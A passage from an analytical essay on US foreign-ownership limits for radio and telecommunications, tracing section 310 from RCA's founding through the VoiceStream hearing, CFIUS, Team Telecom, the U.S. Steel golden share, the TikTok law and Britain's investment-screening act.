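The other January order concerns foreign adversaries rather than foreigners in general. Companies will have to state whether a foreign adversary owns or controls them, or if they are subject to its jurisdiction or direction. The foreign adversaries are China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and the Venezuelan politician Nicolás Maduro.

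The threshold for reporting foreign-adversary control through ownership is 10 percent of votes or equity, according to the National Law Review's *FCC Adopts New Foreign Adversary Attestation and Disclosure Rules Impacting Satellite Operators*. If a Chinese company owns 12 percent of Harbor, Harbor is within the 20 percent limit but must report foreign-adversary control. It would have nothing to report if Thames owned that 12 percent instead. A company that reports foreign-adversary control must also disclose every holding of 5 percent or more, and the public will be able to see which companies have reported such control.

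The order doesn't forbid any investment, but it covers many companies outside section 310(b), including operators of submarine cables and holders of certifications for radio equipment. The commission sorted everyone it covers into three schedules by risk, as Mondaq's *FCC Adopts Expansive New Foreign Adversary Reporting Requirements In Latest Order* describes. Mobile broadband companies, broadcasters with more than six employees, and anyone with a pending or approved foreign-ownership petition are in Schedule A and must answer yes or no. Companies in Schedule B, such as smaller broadcasters, file only if the answer is yes. Those in Schedule C, including amateur radio operators, don't have to file initially.

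Mayer Brown's *FCC’s January Actions Intensify National Security and Foreign Ownership Oversight* (2026) lists the events that will require a company to file again, which include coming under foreign-adversary control, a change in holders of 5 percent or more, and applying for a new license. The order also created a faster procedure for revoking the licenses of companies that do not comply.

The order took effect on 9 June 2026, but the filing period did not start then. The law firm Wiley explained in *FCC Foreign Adversary Control Order Takes Effect June 9* (2026) that the commission still had to set up the reporting process. Companies will have 60 days to file after the commission announces the launch of its online system, and small entities will have 120.

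On 16 June the commission invited comments by 17 August on the information it planned to collect. It expected about 18,000 respondents to spend around two hours each, according to PolicyRisk's *FCC Seeks Foreign Control Data From 18,000 Firms* (2026), a summary of the notice. Wiley's *Wireless Roundup (December 2026)* (2026), dated 1 December, does not list attestations among its key deadlines. This suggests that filing had not yet begun, but a newsletter's list is weak evidence, and no commission announcement confirms whether it had.

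## Judging whether the limits made radio safer

Nobody can measure directly whether the ownership limits made radio safer. The limits have applied to every private American broadcaster since 1927, so there are no similar stations without limits to use as a comparison. If foreigners have rarely used American stations for spying or propaganda, that may be because the limits stopped them or because they found easier methods.

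Cable television is the closest comparison, because the FCC declined in 1980 to apply section 310(b) to it. BiPaolo also lists direct broadcast satellites and subscription television as exempt, and mentions no case of a foreign owner misusing any of these services. That is weak evidence, since she was not looking for such cases and foreigners may have owned few of the companies.

For each of the original fears (losing technology, depending on foreign networks, spying and propaganda), we can still ask whether a cap did anything that other measures did not.

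### Separating the measures of 1919

RCA's founders capped foreign votes at about the same time as they and the Navy took several other steps.

| Measure | Main effect | Could a one-fifth cap have done this? |
|---|---|---|
| General Electric refused the alternator sale | British Marconi did not get exclusive rights | No, because the buyer needed no shares |
| General Electric bought the British shares | British Marconi stopped being a shareholder | No, if it held about 18 percent |
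| American companies shared patents | RCA could use more of the technology it needed | No |
| A naval officer attended RCA's board meetings | The Navy learned about RCA's plans | No |
| RCA capped foreign votes | Foreigners could not later vote more than a fifth of the stock | Yes |

General Electric's refusal to sell dealt with the immediate fear of losing technology. The patent agreements probably did more than the cap to strengthen American radio. Howeth explains that no single company owned enough patents for a complete system. RCA and General Electric agreed to share theirs on the day of RCA's incorporation, and the American Telephone and Telegraph Company and Westinghouse joined them over the next two years. These agreements did not depend on the cap, since a company with 30 percent foreign ownership could have signed the same contracts.

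The cap would have mattered only if foreigners had wanted to buy more than a fifth of RCA's votes. Howeth describes no attempt to do so. The cap may have discouraged one, or perhaps nobody wanted to try.

American ownership did not make RCA especially cooperative. In January 1921 Hooper complained to Young that RCA's staff increasingly told the Navy what equipment it could have, and that cooperation had been better before RCA existed. Howeth calls American Marconi, which was still partly British-owned, "a valuable asset to the Government during the war". The comparison is not entirely fair, because the government had wartime powers over American Marconi that it lacked over RCA in 1921. Still, the comparison weakens the assumption that citizen ownership makes a company serve the government well.

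### Depending on foreign partners

Before the end of 1919, RCA signed a traffic agreement with British Marconi, and on 1 March 1920 it began carrying messages across the Atlantic. If the British government had taken over the country's stations again, RCA would have lost the circuit just as American Marconi had. RCA soon also opened circuits with Japan and Norway, but under agreements American Marconi had already made with those governments.

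RCA's new circuits were a more substantial change. In 1921 RCA reached traffic agreements with Poland, Germany and France, which gave the United States more routes that bypassed Britain. The State Department had Hooper help in the French negotiations, and he persuaded the French authorities that they needed to deal with RCA. The department had turned American Marconi away in 1915 because of the company's foreign affiliation.

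Ownership therefore affected American dependence on Britain, because it influenced which companies American diplomats would help. But the diplomats dropped their objection because the British shares were purchased, and a cap that left British Marconi with 18 percent might not have satisfied them.

In South America the Navy accepted an American chairman's veto as a safeguard instead of a cap on foreign ownership. It approved a joint venture owned equally by RCA, British Marconi, a French company and Germany's Telefunken. Each partner named two directors, and the chairman could veto decisions he considered unfair to a minority. Howeth thinks the veto gave RCA control. Foreign companies held three-quarters of the venture, far more than RCA's charter or the later Radio Act would have allowed, but Bullard and Hooper thought the arrangement was the best way to protect American interests there.

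### Spying on American messages

Sidak doubted the limits' value for security. In an example of his that BiPaolo quotes, a well-financed enemy has a license for a private satellite link and can use it to send secrets abroad. The limits do not apply as long as the enemy does not offer the service to the public. Congress also changed the law in the 1970s to let the FCC license foreign amateur operators whose own countries license Americans. BiPaolo adds that by 1996 people could send information around the world over the internet.

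This is a good answer to the original fear that foreign agents would transmit from American soil, but it is less convincing about the danger that they would read other people's messages. A private satellite link would give Thames Telegraph no access to anyone else's messages, but control of Harbor Wireless would let it choose the people and equipment that handle Harbor's traffic.

BiPaolo imagines a foreign owner installing equipment that supposedly checks call quality but also lets an intelligence service listen, or tampering with the switches that route calls so that part of the network fails. She points out that a foreign power without shares could pay an employee to do the same things, so the ownership limits only make the job harder. That is still a benefit, because an owner can order the work and decide who inspects it, while a bribed technician has to hide it from the employer.

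The FBI gave a more specific reason to care about ownership in the House Committee on Commerce's *Foreign Government Ownership of American Telecommunications Companies* (2000), the record of a hearing on Deutsche Telekom's plan to buy the American wireless company VoiceStream. Larry Parkinson, the bureau's general counsel, explained that investigators often have to tell a telephone company whom they want to wiretap. A foreign government that controls the company could find out which of its agents the FBI has discovered and what American investigators can intercept.

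Parkinson described illegal listening by a telephone company as practically undetectable, even inside the United States. Criminal penalties offer little protection against an offense that nobody notices, so there is a case for checking owners in advance. He also warned that foreign owners could steal trade secrets that American companies sent over the network. The old fear of losing technology had partly become a fear of spying, and who owned the company was relevant to that risk.

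None of this shows that a fixed percentage is the right safeguard. Parkinson said the risk existed even with private foreign owners and varied with the degree of foreign control, the design of the network and the location of its equipment. He did not ask Congress for a lower limit.

BiPaolo also argues that the government had other ways to deal with hostile owners. An obvious enemy was unlikely to apply for a license or get one, and since 1988 the President had been able to block foreign takeovers that threatened national security. This power and the power to seize stations both work best against threats the government recognizes in time, so neither fully replaces a limit that applies to everyone.

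### The VoiceStream hearing

Deutsche Telekom announced its bid for VoiceStream in July 2000. The German government and a state bank together owned about 58 percent of Deutsche Telekom, a stake the merger would reduce to about 44 percent. Senator Ernest Hollings and Representative John Dingell argued that the ban on licenses for foreign governments already ruled out the deal. But Deutsche Telekom wanted to own the licensees' parent company, and the FCC could approve foreign shareholdings in a parent company, including those of governments.

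Hollings proposed to ban companies more than 25 percent owned by a foreign government from taking over American telecommunications companies. He said he welcomed private foreign investors and had no objection when Britain's Vodafone bought the American company AirTouch. Dingell and Representative Edward Markey, who had introduced a similar House bill, said government ownership made the security risks worse. They also thought it unfair for private American companies to have to compete with a business whose owner regulated its home market.

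FCC chairman William Kennard denied that foreign governments got "a free pass". Even for investors from WTO countries, the commission would refuse a deal that posed a very high risk to competition or a threat to national security. It could approve a deal with conditions if they would solve the problem. The commission deferred to agencies such as the FBI and the Defense Department on security.

Kevin Di Gregory of the Justice Department said that in several cases over the previous two years, his department and the FBI had asked the commission to withhold approval until a company signed a security agreement. The commission then made compliance a condition of the license. The agreements required companies to keep in the United States the equipment that handled domestic calls, give American investigators access for lawful wiretaps, and protect customer records and secret information about investigations.

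VoiceStream already had such an agreement, made after Hutchison Whampoa of Hong Kong invested in the company. John Stanton, VoiceStream's chief executive, said breaking the agreement could lead to fines or the loss of licenses.

These conditions addressed the danger more directly than a share limit. Requiring Harbor to keep its wiretap system in the United States and restrict who can use it protects investigations whether Thames owns 10 percent of Harbor's parent or all of it. A 25 percent cap would not stop a shareholder with 20 percent from asking a friendly manager for access.

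But the government needed some way to make companies accept the conditions. Parkinson said the review processes gave it "leverage", and Di Gregory opposed a bill that would have ended the FCC's public-interest review of mergers. The 25 percent threshold helped because foreign investors had to ask for approval to exceed it. This is probably the best argument against simply repealing the parent-company limit, although another kind of review could give the government the same leverage.

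Japan's NTT, which was 53 percent government-owned, wanted to buy Verio, an American internet company. According to Morton Bahr, president of the Communications Workers of America, CFIUS, the U.S. government committee that reviews foreign takeovers, cleared the deal in August 2000. During the review, NTT agreed to improve Verio's handling of law enforcement requests for access to its networks. The U.S. government got this promise without any fixed limit on foreign ownership.

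Di Gregory's and Parkinson's testimony is better evidence of what a government can negotiate than of whether companies obeyed. Their agencies, the Justice Department and the FBI, had reason to praise a process they ran themselves, and neither witness said how many intrusions the agreements had prevented. If illegal listening is practically undetectable, the lack of known violations is not very reassuring.

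Sidak also testified, mainly about competition. Hollings thought government backing let Deutsche Telekom raise money cheaply, and mentioned its recent $14 billion bond issue. Sidak replied that the company's AA-minus credit rating was below the German government's AAA and the same as Verizon's. He estimated Deutsche Telekom's cost of capital at 12.8 percent a year, higher than that of Verizon, AT&T, Sprint, SBC or BellSouth. These figures weaken the claim of a large subsidy, but they have no bearing on whether a foreign government might use its ownership to spy.

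Congress did not enact the proposed ban, and Deutsche Telekom completed the purchase in 2001.

### Propaganda and free speech

By 1995 the FCC thought the original security reason for limiting foreign ownership of parent companies was weaker than in the 1930s. So many companies now provided communications services that no single foreign-owned company could take over the country's networks in wartime. The FCC still treated broadcasters more strictly because they choose their programs.

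BiPaolo records several objections from the industry. The Motion Picture Association of America thought foreign propaganda was less of a risk now that people had many more sources of information. Heftel Broadcasting pointed out that public television already showed many British programs, but American licensees chose them. Heftel wanted more foreign investment, yet its argument supports part of the FCC's case, because if the important decision is what to put on the air, it matters who controls the station.

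A foreign government could reach American homes by satellite, cable or the internet without owning a station. Owning one might also give it an established local audience that does not know who is behind the programs. If Thames secretly controlled Harbor, listeners might trust a report they would doubt under Thames's own name. Requiring Harbor to announce its owner on the air would reduce that danger without capping foreign ownership, but Thames could still choose the programs.

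Sidak argues that the limits unconstitutionally restrict free speech. This objection is stronger for broadcasters than for telephone companies, because the FCC's reasoning about broadcasters is based on what a foreign owner might say. Excluding that owner also deprives Americans of programs they might want to hear. But the limits do not ban any message, and a foreign producer can still offer programs to American stations.

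The courts have been more willing to accept the limits. In *Moving Phones Partnership v. FCC* (1993), the federal appeals court in Washington rejected an argument by applicants for cellular telephone licenses that the limits denied aliens equal protection of the law. The court required only a rational basis for treating aliens differently, and accepted Congress's concern about foreign influence. Because this was an equal-protection case about telephone licenses, it did not settle the free-speech objection for broadcasters. It also does not show that the limits made anyone safer, since a limit can have a rational basis without doing so.

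### The cost to consumers and investors

Sidak blames the limits for less innovation and higher prices. A foreign company that builds or expands an American network gives customers another choice, so existing companies may have to cut their prices. The effect is hard to measure because investors who decide not to bid because of the law leave no record.

Two investments in the 1990s show how hard it is to measure the limits' effect on foreign investment. British Telecom sought about 20 percent of the long-distance company MCI, and Deutsche Telekom and France Telecom together sought the same share of Sprint. BiPaolo reports comments at the time that the foreign companies might have invested more "but for" section 310(b). She doesn't estimate how much more.

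The stakes were below the 25 percent threshold for parent companies, perhaps to leave room for other foreign shareholders. If other foreigners held 4 percent of Sprint, for example, the total would be 24 percent. But investors may stop at 20 percent for many reasons, so the figure alone does not prove that the law limited them. In Sprint's case, 20 percent was enough to give the French and German companies a board member each.

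VoiceStream is better evidence of what foreign investment could do. Foreign companies already owned about a third of it before the Deutsche Telekom deal, and Stanton told the House Committee on Commerce that he could not have raised all the money he needed in the United States. Hutchison Whampoa had invested $1.2 billion, and Sonera, majority-owned by the Finnish government, had invested nearly $1 billion. VoiceStream had 2.5 million subscribers and charged an average of about 12 cents a minute, half the industry average.

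Stanton wanted approval for a sale, so he had an interest in stressing these benefits. He also credited new wireless companies in general with a 57 percent fall in prices over less than five years, and some of those companies may have relied on American money. Since the government let Sonera and Hutchison Whampoa invest, VoiceStream's story is better evidence of the harm a strict ban would have done than of the harm section 310 did. The existing rules mainly burdened VoiceStream with delay, legal work and compliance with its security agreement.

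Hollings's figures give a rough idea of what a ban might have cost VoiceStream's shareholders. He said Deutsche Telekom was offering $55 billion, or $22,000 per subscriber, whereas no buyer in an earlier merger had paid more than $12,000. At $12,000, the 2.5 million subscribers would have been worth $30 billion, which is $25 billion less than the offer. This estimate is unreliable because another bidder might have paid more than $12,000, or Deutsche Telekom might have been overpaying. Some of the loss would also have fallen on foreign shareholders.

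### Section 310 in trade disputes

The limits also gave other governments an argument for keeping out American companies. In 1992 the European Commission complained that the limits "virtually preclude" foreign companies from offering telephone services by radio in the United States. Most telephone companies needed radio or satellite links somewhere in their networks, so the limits could affect much more of their business than radio.

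Senator Robert Byrd said in 1995 that section 310 had not kept foreign carriers out of the American market, but that foreign countries used it as an excuse to restrict American companies. If he was right, the section protected very little and hurt the United States diplomatically.

The argument extended to entertainment. Canada taxed a Canadian edition of *Sports Illustrated* and replaced an American country-music channel on its cable systems with a Canadian one. When American officials called such policies protectionism, other governments replied that section 310 protected American culture in the same way. This was awkward for the United States, which, according to BiPaolo, earned more from exporting entertainment than from any other industry except aviation.

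The restrictions gave American negotiators something to trade. In the 1997 WTO agreement, the United States promised to allow unlimited indirect foreign investment in its telephone companies. Representative Michael Oxley said the deal would have been impossible without that offer. According to Richard Fisher, the deputy US trade representative, only 17 percent of the world's 20 largest telecommunications markets had been open to American companies before the agreement. Afterwards they had access to more than 95 percent of the world market.

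The agreement covered many other commitments, so not all the credit is due to the FCC's more generous treatment of foreign investors. BiPaolo thought foreign resistance was mainly protectionist, which suggests that some governments would have found another excuse if Congress had repealed section 310. Hollings made a similar point at the hearing, saying that Spain, Italy and Hong Kong had all turned away foreign buyers with government owners even though they belonged to the WTO.

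## Choosing among other controls on foreign investment

Even without an ownership cap, a government can have the kind of leverage that made companies like VoiceStream accept security conditions. It can review individual deals, attach conditions to licenses or contracts, or hold a special share.

### CFIUS: reviewing deals one at a time

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) is a group of federal agencies, led by the Treasury, that checks foreign investments for security risks. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS)* (2026), CFIUS can review any deal that could give a foreigner control of an American business. It can also review smaller investments in businesses that handle critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data, as well as some purchases of real estate.

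CFIUS's regulations define control by whether the investor could decide important matters, such as selling the company or replacing its managers, and set no percentage threshold. For a smaller stake in a sensitive business, the test is whether the investor gets unpublished technical information, a board seat or observer, or a say in important decisions about the technology, infrastructure or data.

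Suppose Harbor Wireless makes military radios, and Thames Telegraph, a foreign company, buys 3 percent of it along with the right to send an observer to board meetings. CFIUS can review that purchase, but it normally could not review a purely passive purchase of 8 percent on the stock exchange. An ownership cap would count the 8 percent purchase more heavily and would not count the observer right at all.

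CFIUS can review investments like British Marconi's 18 percent stake in American Marconi, which came with two board seats. It cannot review a deal like the attempted purchase of the Alexanderson alternator, because that involved no investment in an American business. It also generally has no power over a foreigner who starts a new American business.

Most filings are voluntary, but an investor must file if it is buying control of, or certain rights in, a company that would need a license to export its critical technology to that investor. It must also file if a foreign government owns at least 49 percent of the investor and the investor is acquiring at least 25 percent of the votes in a sensitive business. These mandatory filings are due 30 days before the deal closes, and the penalty for not filing can reach $5 million or the value of the deal, whichever is greater.

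Other investors file because clearance protects them. CFIUS will not normally reopen a deal it has cleared unless the parties misled it or broke their promises. HSF Kramer's *Observations on the 2025 CFIUS Annual Report* (2026) points out that if the parties never file, CFIUS's power to call in the deal never expires.

The parties can submit a short declaration, which CFIUS assesses in 30 days, or a full notice. A notice gets a 45-day review and, if necessary, a 45-day investigation, which CFIUS can extend by 15 days in extraordinary circumstances. If CFIUS refers the deal to the President, he has 15 days to decide. In its annual report, CFIUS gave these results for filings made in 2025:

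| Filings in 2025 | Number |
|---|---:|
| Declarations | 140 |
| Declarations that CFIUS cleared without a full notice | 92 |
| Full notices | 207 |
| Notices that went on to an investigation | 114 |
| Notices that the parties withdrew | 61 |
| Withdrawn notices that the parties filed again | 51 |
| Notices that CFIUS cleared with a mitigation agreement | 15 |
| Notices that ended in a presidential prohibition | 2 |

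CFIUS reviews can run past their time limits. When the parties withdraw a notice and refile it, the clock restarts, so a difficult case can take twice the official maximum. Clifford Chance's *CFIUS 2025 Annual Report* (2026) reports that the share of notices withdrawn and refiled rose from 18 percent in 2023 to 25 percent in 2025. Government shutdowns also stop the clock, and the one that began on 1 October 2025 lasted 43 days. CFIUS says it cleared 67 percent of deals in the first stage, but that figure doesn't count shutdown days.

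The President can block a deal or order the investor to sell a business it has already bought. Courts cannot review his conclusion about national security. But a federal appeals court ruled in 2014, in *Ralls v. CFIUS*, that the investor must be able to see and answer the unclassified evidence.

An order to sell does not guarantee a sale. In 2025 President Trump ordered the Chinese company Suirui to give up Jupiter Systems, an American maker of video displays. The Justice Department had to sue in February 2026 to enforce the order and called the case the first of its kind, according to Dechert's *2026 FDI and National Security Review* (2026).

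CFIUS can also miss deals that nobody reports. In 2025 it found thousands of possible cases, looked into 90, opened formal inquiries into 62 and asked for filings in nine. Most of the others may have been harmless or outside its jurisdiction, but the published figures do not show how many risky investments it failed to find.

### Mitigation agreements: conditions in return for clearance

A mitigation agreement is a set of binding security conditions that the parties accept so that a deal can go ahead. CFIUS's conditions in 2025 included keeping equipment in the United States, separating computer networks, restricting who could see certain technology, and appointing a government-approved security officer or director. Some agreements required the company to keep supplying the government for a set period.

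Thames could therefore own 40 percent of Harbor without seeing the designs of Harbor's military radios. It might even own the whole company if the agreement also limited its contact with Harbor's engineers.

CFIUS is in the strongest position before it clears a deal, because the investor usually wants to close quickly. In seven cases from 2025, the parties abandoned their deals after CFIUS either found no conditions that would remove the risk or proposed conditions the parties would not accept. Once a deal closes, CFIUS has to check whether the company is keeping its promises.

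By the end of 2025, the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) was monitoring 234 sets of conditions on foreign investments. It made 40 site visits that year, while Wiley Rein's *CFIUS 2024 Annual Report* gives 79 for 2024. The government shutdown may have prevented some of the 2025 visits. At the 2025 rate, each set of conditions would get a visit about once every six years on average. CFIUS also relies on company reports, outside auditors and security staff inside the companies.

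CFIUS also imposed five penalties in 2024 but none in 2025, even where it found violations that year, according to Fenwick's *CFIUS 2025 Annual Report*. The law still allows heavy fines, and CFIUS may have thought that fixing the problems was enough. But a company might take the drop into account when deciding how much to spend on compliance.

VoiceStream's later history offers some evidence about whether companies obey mitigation agreements. Under Deutsche Telekom it became T-Mobile US, which signed one in 2018 when it was buying Sprint. In 2024 CFIUS announced a $60 million penalty against T-Mobile for violating the agreement by failing to prevent unauthorized access to sensitive data in 2020 and 2021 and by reporting some incidents late. The agreement did not prevent these violations, but it gave the government specific terms to enforce.

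### Team Telecom: security conditions on licenses

Telecommunications companies with foreign owners often face another review, by a committee known as Team Telecom. It grew out of the informal consultations that the FBI and the Justice Department described to Congress in 2000. An April 2020 executive order gave it formal membership and deadlines. The Attorney General leads it, and the other members are the Secretaries of Defense and Homeland Security.

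A Team Telecom review starts with an application to the FCC. The FCC generally refers applications to Team Telecom when companies with significant foreign ownership want to provide international service, land a submarine cable or exceed the section 310(b) benchmark. Team Telecom can then recommend approval, approval with security conditions, or refusal. The FCC decides, though it usually defers to Team Telecom on security.

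Team Telecom's review begins with a license application, so it can cover a foreign company that builds an American network from scratch, which CFIUS usually cannot. The German-backed operator of the Sayville station would have had to answer Team Telecom's questions before sending any messages.

Long reviews can put pressure on companies. *International Telecommunications Mergers*, by Lacey, George and George, records a complaint that the FBI used exhaustive scrutiny to extract concessions from foreign buyers. Deutsche Telekom needed about ten months to complete its purchase of VoiceStream. Under the 2020 order, Team Telecom has 120 days for an initial review and another 90 if it needs a second one. But the 120 days start only when Team Telecom decides that the applicant has fully answered its questions, so applicants still can't predict how long the whole review will take.

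Team Telecom can also review an existing license. China Telecom's American subsidiary had operated under written security promises since 2007. In April 2020 the executive branch recommended that the FCC revoke its authorization, partly because the company had broken those promises. The commission did so in October 2021. The order ended the company's telephone services in the United States but did not cover businesses that need no such authorization, such as data centers.

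### Defense contractors: owning a company without running it

In 1932 the Secretary of the Navy said he could not share war plans with a board that included even one foreigner. Today's rules for defense contractors avoid that problem by letting a foreigner own a company while Americans run it.

A company that wants classified contracts needs a security clearance for the business itself. It cannot get one under the rules of the National Industrial Security Program until it has dealt with any foreign ownership, control or influence. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency handles most of these cases.

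The company has to disclose foreign holdings of 5 percent or more, foreign directors, foreign debts and substantial income from abroad. It also has to report large blocks of shares held in names that conceal the beneficial owner. These disclosures would have revealed much of what American Marconi's share register did not show, including its contracts with its British parent.

The remedy depends on how much power the foreign owner has. If Thames owns part or all of Harbor, the usual choices are:

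| Thames's position | Arrangement | Effect on Thames |
|---|---|---|
| Shares, but no right to a board seat | Board resolution | Harbor's board formally excludes Thames from classified information |
| A board seat, but no control | Security control agreement | Thames keeps its director, but at least one independent American director joins the board |
| Control | Special security agreement | Thames keeps some directors, but independent Americans outnumber them |
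| Control | Proxy agreement or voting trust | Thames gives up nearly all its power over the business |

Under a special security agreement, Harbor may need extra approval to see the most sensitive secrets, because Thames still has people on Harbor's board. A proxy agreement avoids that restriction by transferring the votes on Thames's shares to at least three American citizens who have security clearances and no previous ties to either company. They run Harbor independently, and Thames cannot dismiss them over business decisions it dislikes.

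Thames still receives Harbor's profits. The agreement can require Thames's consent for a few major steps, such as selling or merging Harbor, mortgaging its assets or filing for bankruptcy. A voting trust works in much the same way, except that the trustees become the legal owners of the shares.

Harbor would then be 100 percent foreign-owned but managed by Americans. Spanish International was exactly 20 percent foreign-owned, but the judge considered it foreign-controlled. Together, the two cases are probably the clearest evidence that ownership and control need separate rules.

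A proxy board greatly restricts the investor. Thames cannot merge Harbor's research with its own or move engineers freely between the two companies, though it may have bought Harbor to do so. Thames may also still influence Harbor informally despite the board. The proxy holders may need Thames's money for a new factory, and they know that a disappointed owner can refuse to invest.

The bigger limitation is that the government's power comes from the contract. If Harbor no longer wants classified work, it can end the arrangement by giving up its clearance. CFIUS can use the same tools more widely, since it lists proxy agreements and voting trusts among the conditions it may require for a deal.

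### The golden share in U.S. Steel

A golden share gives a government special rights in a company, usually including a veto, without a large investment. The United States obtained one in June 2025, when Japan's Nippon Steel bought U.S. Steel for $14.1 billion. President Biden had blocked the purchase in January. President Trump ordered a new review and then allowed the deal on conditions. According to Weil's *Presidential Action Regarding Nippon Steel Establishes Two New Significant CFIUS Precedents*, this was apparently the first time a President had reopened a review that a predecessor had closed.

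Nippon owns all of U.S. Steel's ordinary stock. The government has one share of a special class, which Holland & Knight (2025) describes as nontransferable, with no dividends and no votes beyond its listed rights. The government can appoint one director, and U.S. Steel needs the government's consent to cut the promised investment, change its name or headquarters, move production or jobs abroad, or buy certain competitors, among other things. Argus Media's *Nippon adopts terms for US Steel purchase* (2025) reports ten such limitations.

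These rights are in U.S. Steel's certificate of incorporation, making them a charter control like RCA's limit on foreign votes. RCA's shareholders could remove that limit themselves, but Nippon cannot remove these rights alone, because Delaware law gives the holders of a class of stock a vote on changes that would harm the class's rights. Trump also got a director with a vote, whereas the Navy's representative at RCA seems to have been only an observer.

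Within three months of acquiring its golden share in U.S. Steel, the government threatened to use it. In September 2025 the company told 800 workers at Granite City, Illinois, that production would stop in November, though it planned to keep paying them. Fortune (2025) reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called the chief executive and said Trump would use the golden share to prevent the stoppage. The company reversed its decision within days. The White House later confirmed in a statement to Transport Topics (2025) that its intervention had relied on this threat.

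So the share worked quickly, without a formal veto. But the dispute was about keeping a plant open, and an American owner might also have decided to close it. The government had obtained this power to reduce the risks of foreign ownership, yet it became a way to influence ordinary business decisions. Some people will consider that a benefit, since a country may want steel plants in reserve for a war. Future investors may respond by demanding a lower price or buying elsewhere. The Congressional Research Service's *Nippon Steel’s Acquisition of U.S. Steel* suggests that the government's use of the share could affect how companies judge the American investment climate.

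The share's effect also depends heavily on who holds it. According to S&P Global, Trump or someone he names gives or refuses consent while he is President, and the Treasury and Commerce Departments do so afterwards. Fortune (2025) noted that the companies did not publish the full security agreement when the deal closed. On 20 November, five months after the purchase, Trump's *Letter From the President to United States Steel Corporation* (2025) named a Commerce Department official to exercise the consent rights and another to fill the director's seat.

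A golden share also covers only the matters it lists. U.S. Steel's focuses on plants, jobs and investment. It would do little to stop an owner from copying a design or reading a customer's messages unless the charter or security agreement covered those too.

### Limits aimed only at named adversaries

Most foreign investors in the United States come from friendly countries, and a general cap restricts them all. It can also cause legal trouble abroad. In 2013 the Congressional Research Service quoted an estimate that significant investment controls would probably violate more than forty American trade and investment treaties. A law can avoid much of both problems by naming the countries it targets, as the FCC's 2026 attestations do for disclosure.

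Congress went further in April 2024 with the Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act, usually known as the TikTok law. The law covers China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. It treats a company as controlled by an adversary in any of these cases:

- The company has its headquarters or principal place of business in one of the four countries, or is organized under that country's laws.
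- Persons or companies based in those countries together own at least 20 percent of it, directly or indirectly.
- It is subject to the direction or control of such a person or company.

The 20 percent test is slightly stricter than the one-fifth limit for radio licensees, because it doesn't allow Chinese ownership of exactly 20 percent and the radio limit does. The last test also applies to a company with no shareholders from adversary countries if someone in one of those countries directs the company by contract or other means.

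Congress named TikTok and its Chinese owner, ByteDance, in the law. For other large apps, the President must first find a significant threat to national security. The law forbids app stores and hosting companies from distributing or supporting such an app, but does not fine users or block the app directly. Those companies face penalties of up to $5,000 per user. With TikTok's 200 million American users, the theoretical maximum would be $1 trillion, a threat that was hard for them to ignore.

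Congress did not rely on the 20 percent ownership figure alone. TikTok could avoid the ban through a "qualified divestiture", which required the President to find that the app would no longer be controlled by a foreign adversary and that its American business would have no operational relationship with ByteDance. That ruled out cooperating on the recommendation algorithm or agreeing to share data.

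The Supreme Court upheld the law in *TikTok v. Garland* in January 2025, which partly answers Sidak's free-speech objection to ownership limits. But the Court relied on the danger that China could collect Americans' data, and did not decide whether fear of foreign propaganda would have been enough to justify the law.

The TikTok sale closed on 22 January 2026. Axios' *TikTok divestiture deal closes* (2026) reported that Oracle, the private equity firm Silver Lake and the Abu Dhabi investment firm MGX would together own 45 percent of the new joint venture. ByteDance kept 19.9 percent, according to SiliconANGLE's *That was a long wait, but TikTok US is finally a done deal* (2026). Under the plan TechInformed described in December, affiliates of existing ByteDance investors were to own 30.1 percent, leaving 5 percent for other new investors. Most of the board's seven members are American, according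 to Search Engine Journal's *TikTok US Deal Closes After Years Of Regulatory Uncertainty*.

ByteDance's stake is 0.1 percentage points below the limit, which applies to the combined stakes of owners from the four countries, including indirect ones. If Chinese investors held just 1 percent of the shares that ByteDance does not own, the total would rise by 0.8 points to 20.7 percent. The venture therefore meets the ownership test only if Chinese investors hold almost none of the remaining shares, directly or indirectly.

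MGX's 15 percent does not count because the United Arab Emirates is not on the list, but it would count under the radio rules. ByteDance and MGX together own 34.9 percent of the venture, so it could not hold a broadcast license, and a company it controlled would need the FCC's approval to hold one.

The law set a deadline of 19 January 2025 and allowed one extension of up to 90 days if a sale was well under way. Trump repeatedly ordered the government not to enforce it. In September 2025 he declared the proposed arrangement a qualified divestiture, and the sale closed a year late. Even with a numerical limit, a deadline and very large fines, the law depended on the President being willing to enforce it. The ownership percentages also can't show whether the venture operates independently of ByteDance, because that depends on who supplies and updates the algorithm.

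### The United Kingdom: a percentage that starts a review

Britain's National Security and Investment Act 2021 sets fixed ownership thresholds but does not ban investors from exceeding them. An investor must notify the government before its shares or votes in certain companies exceed 25 percent, exceed 50 percent, or reach 75 percent. When the Act took effect in January 2022, this requirement covered 17 sensitive areas of the economy, including communications and defense.

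At the lowest threshold, more than a quarter of the votes, a shareholder can block major changes to a British company, such as amendments to its constitution, because these need a three-quarters majority. The fractions in American radio law have no such clear explanation.

The Act applies to British investors as well as foreign ones. If Thames and a London pension fund each want 30 percent of a British radio company in one of the sensitive areas, both have to notify the government, although it may worry about only one of them. The government therefore doesn't have to determine an investor's nationality before the review begins, but many harmless investors have to file.

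The government has 30 working days to clear a deal or call it in for a full assessment. The assessment takes up to 30 more working days, with a possible extension of 45. The process can therefore take up to 105 working days, or about five months, and longer if officials pause the count to ask for information or the investor agrees to more time. A minister can then approve the deal, impose conditions or block it.

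A deal completed without the required approval is legally void, so the buyer does not acquire the shares. This gives buyers a stronger incentive to file than a fine would, though the Act also allows fines of up to 5 percent of worldwide turnover or £10 million, whichever is higher, and prison for some offenses.

Notification is voluntary for stakes below 25 percent or outside the sensitive areas. The government can still call in a deal that gives an investor material influence over a company's policy. It generally has up to five years after the deal, or six months after learning of it, to do so, while CFIUS has no such deadline.

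The weakness of the fixed steps is that an investor can gain significant power between them without having to notify. Thames would have to notify if it went from 20 to 26 percent, but it could then go to 50 percent without another mandatory notification, even though 50 percent is enough to stop anyone else from choosing the board.

A government can also undo a completed deal. In July 2021 Nexperia, a Dutch company with a Chinese parent, increased its stake in a Welsh chip factory, Newport Wafer Fab, from 14 to 100 percent. In November 2022 a British minister ordered it to sell at least 86 percent. By then Nexperia had owned the whole factory for sixteen months, and it would keep what it had learned there even after selling.

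### Comparing the controls

In the table below, "certainty" means how well an investor can predict the result before investing. "Reach beyond shares" covers influence through contracts, data, technology and management. The ratings are judgments based on the rules and cases above, since no study has compared all these controls on the same investments.

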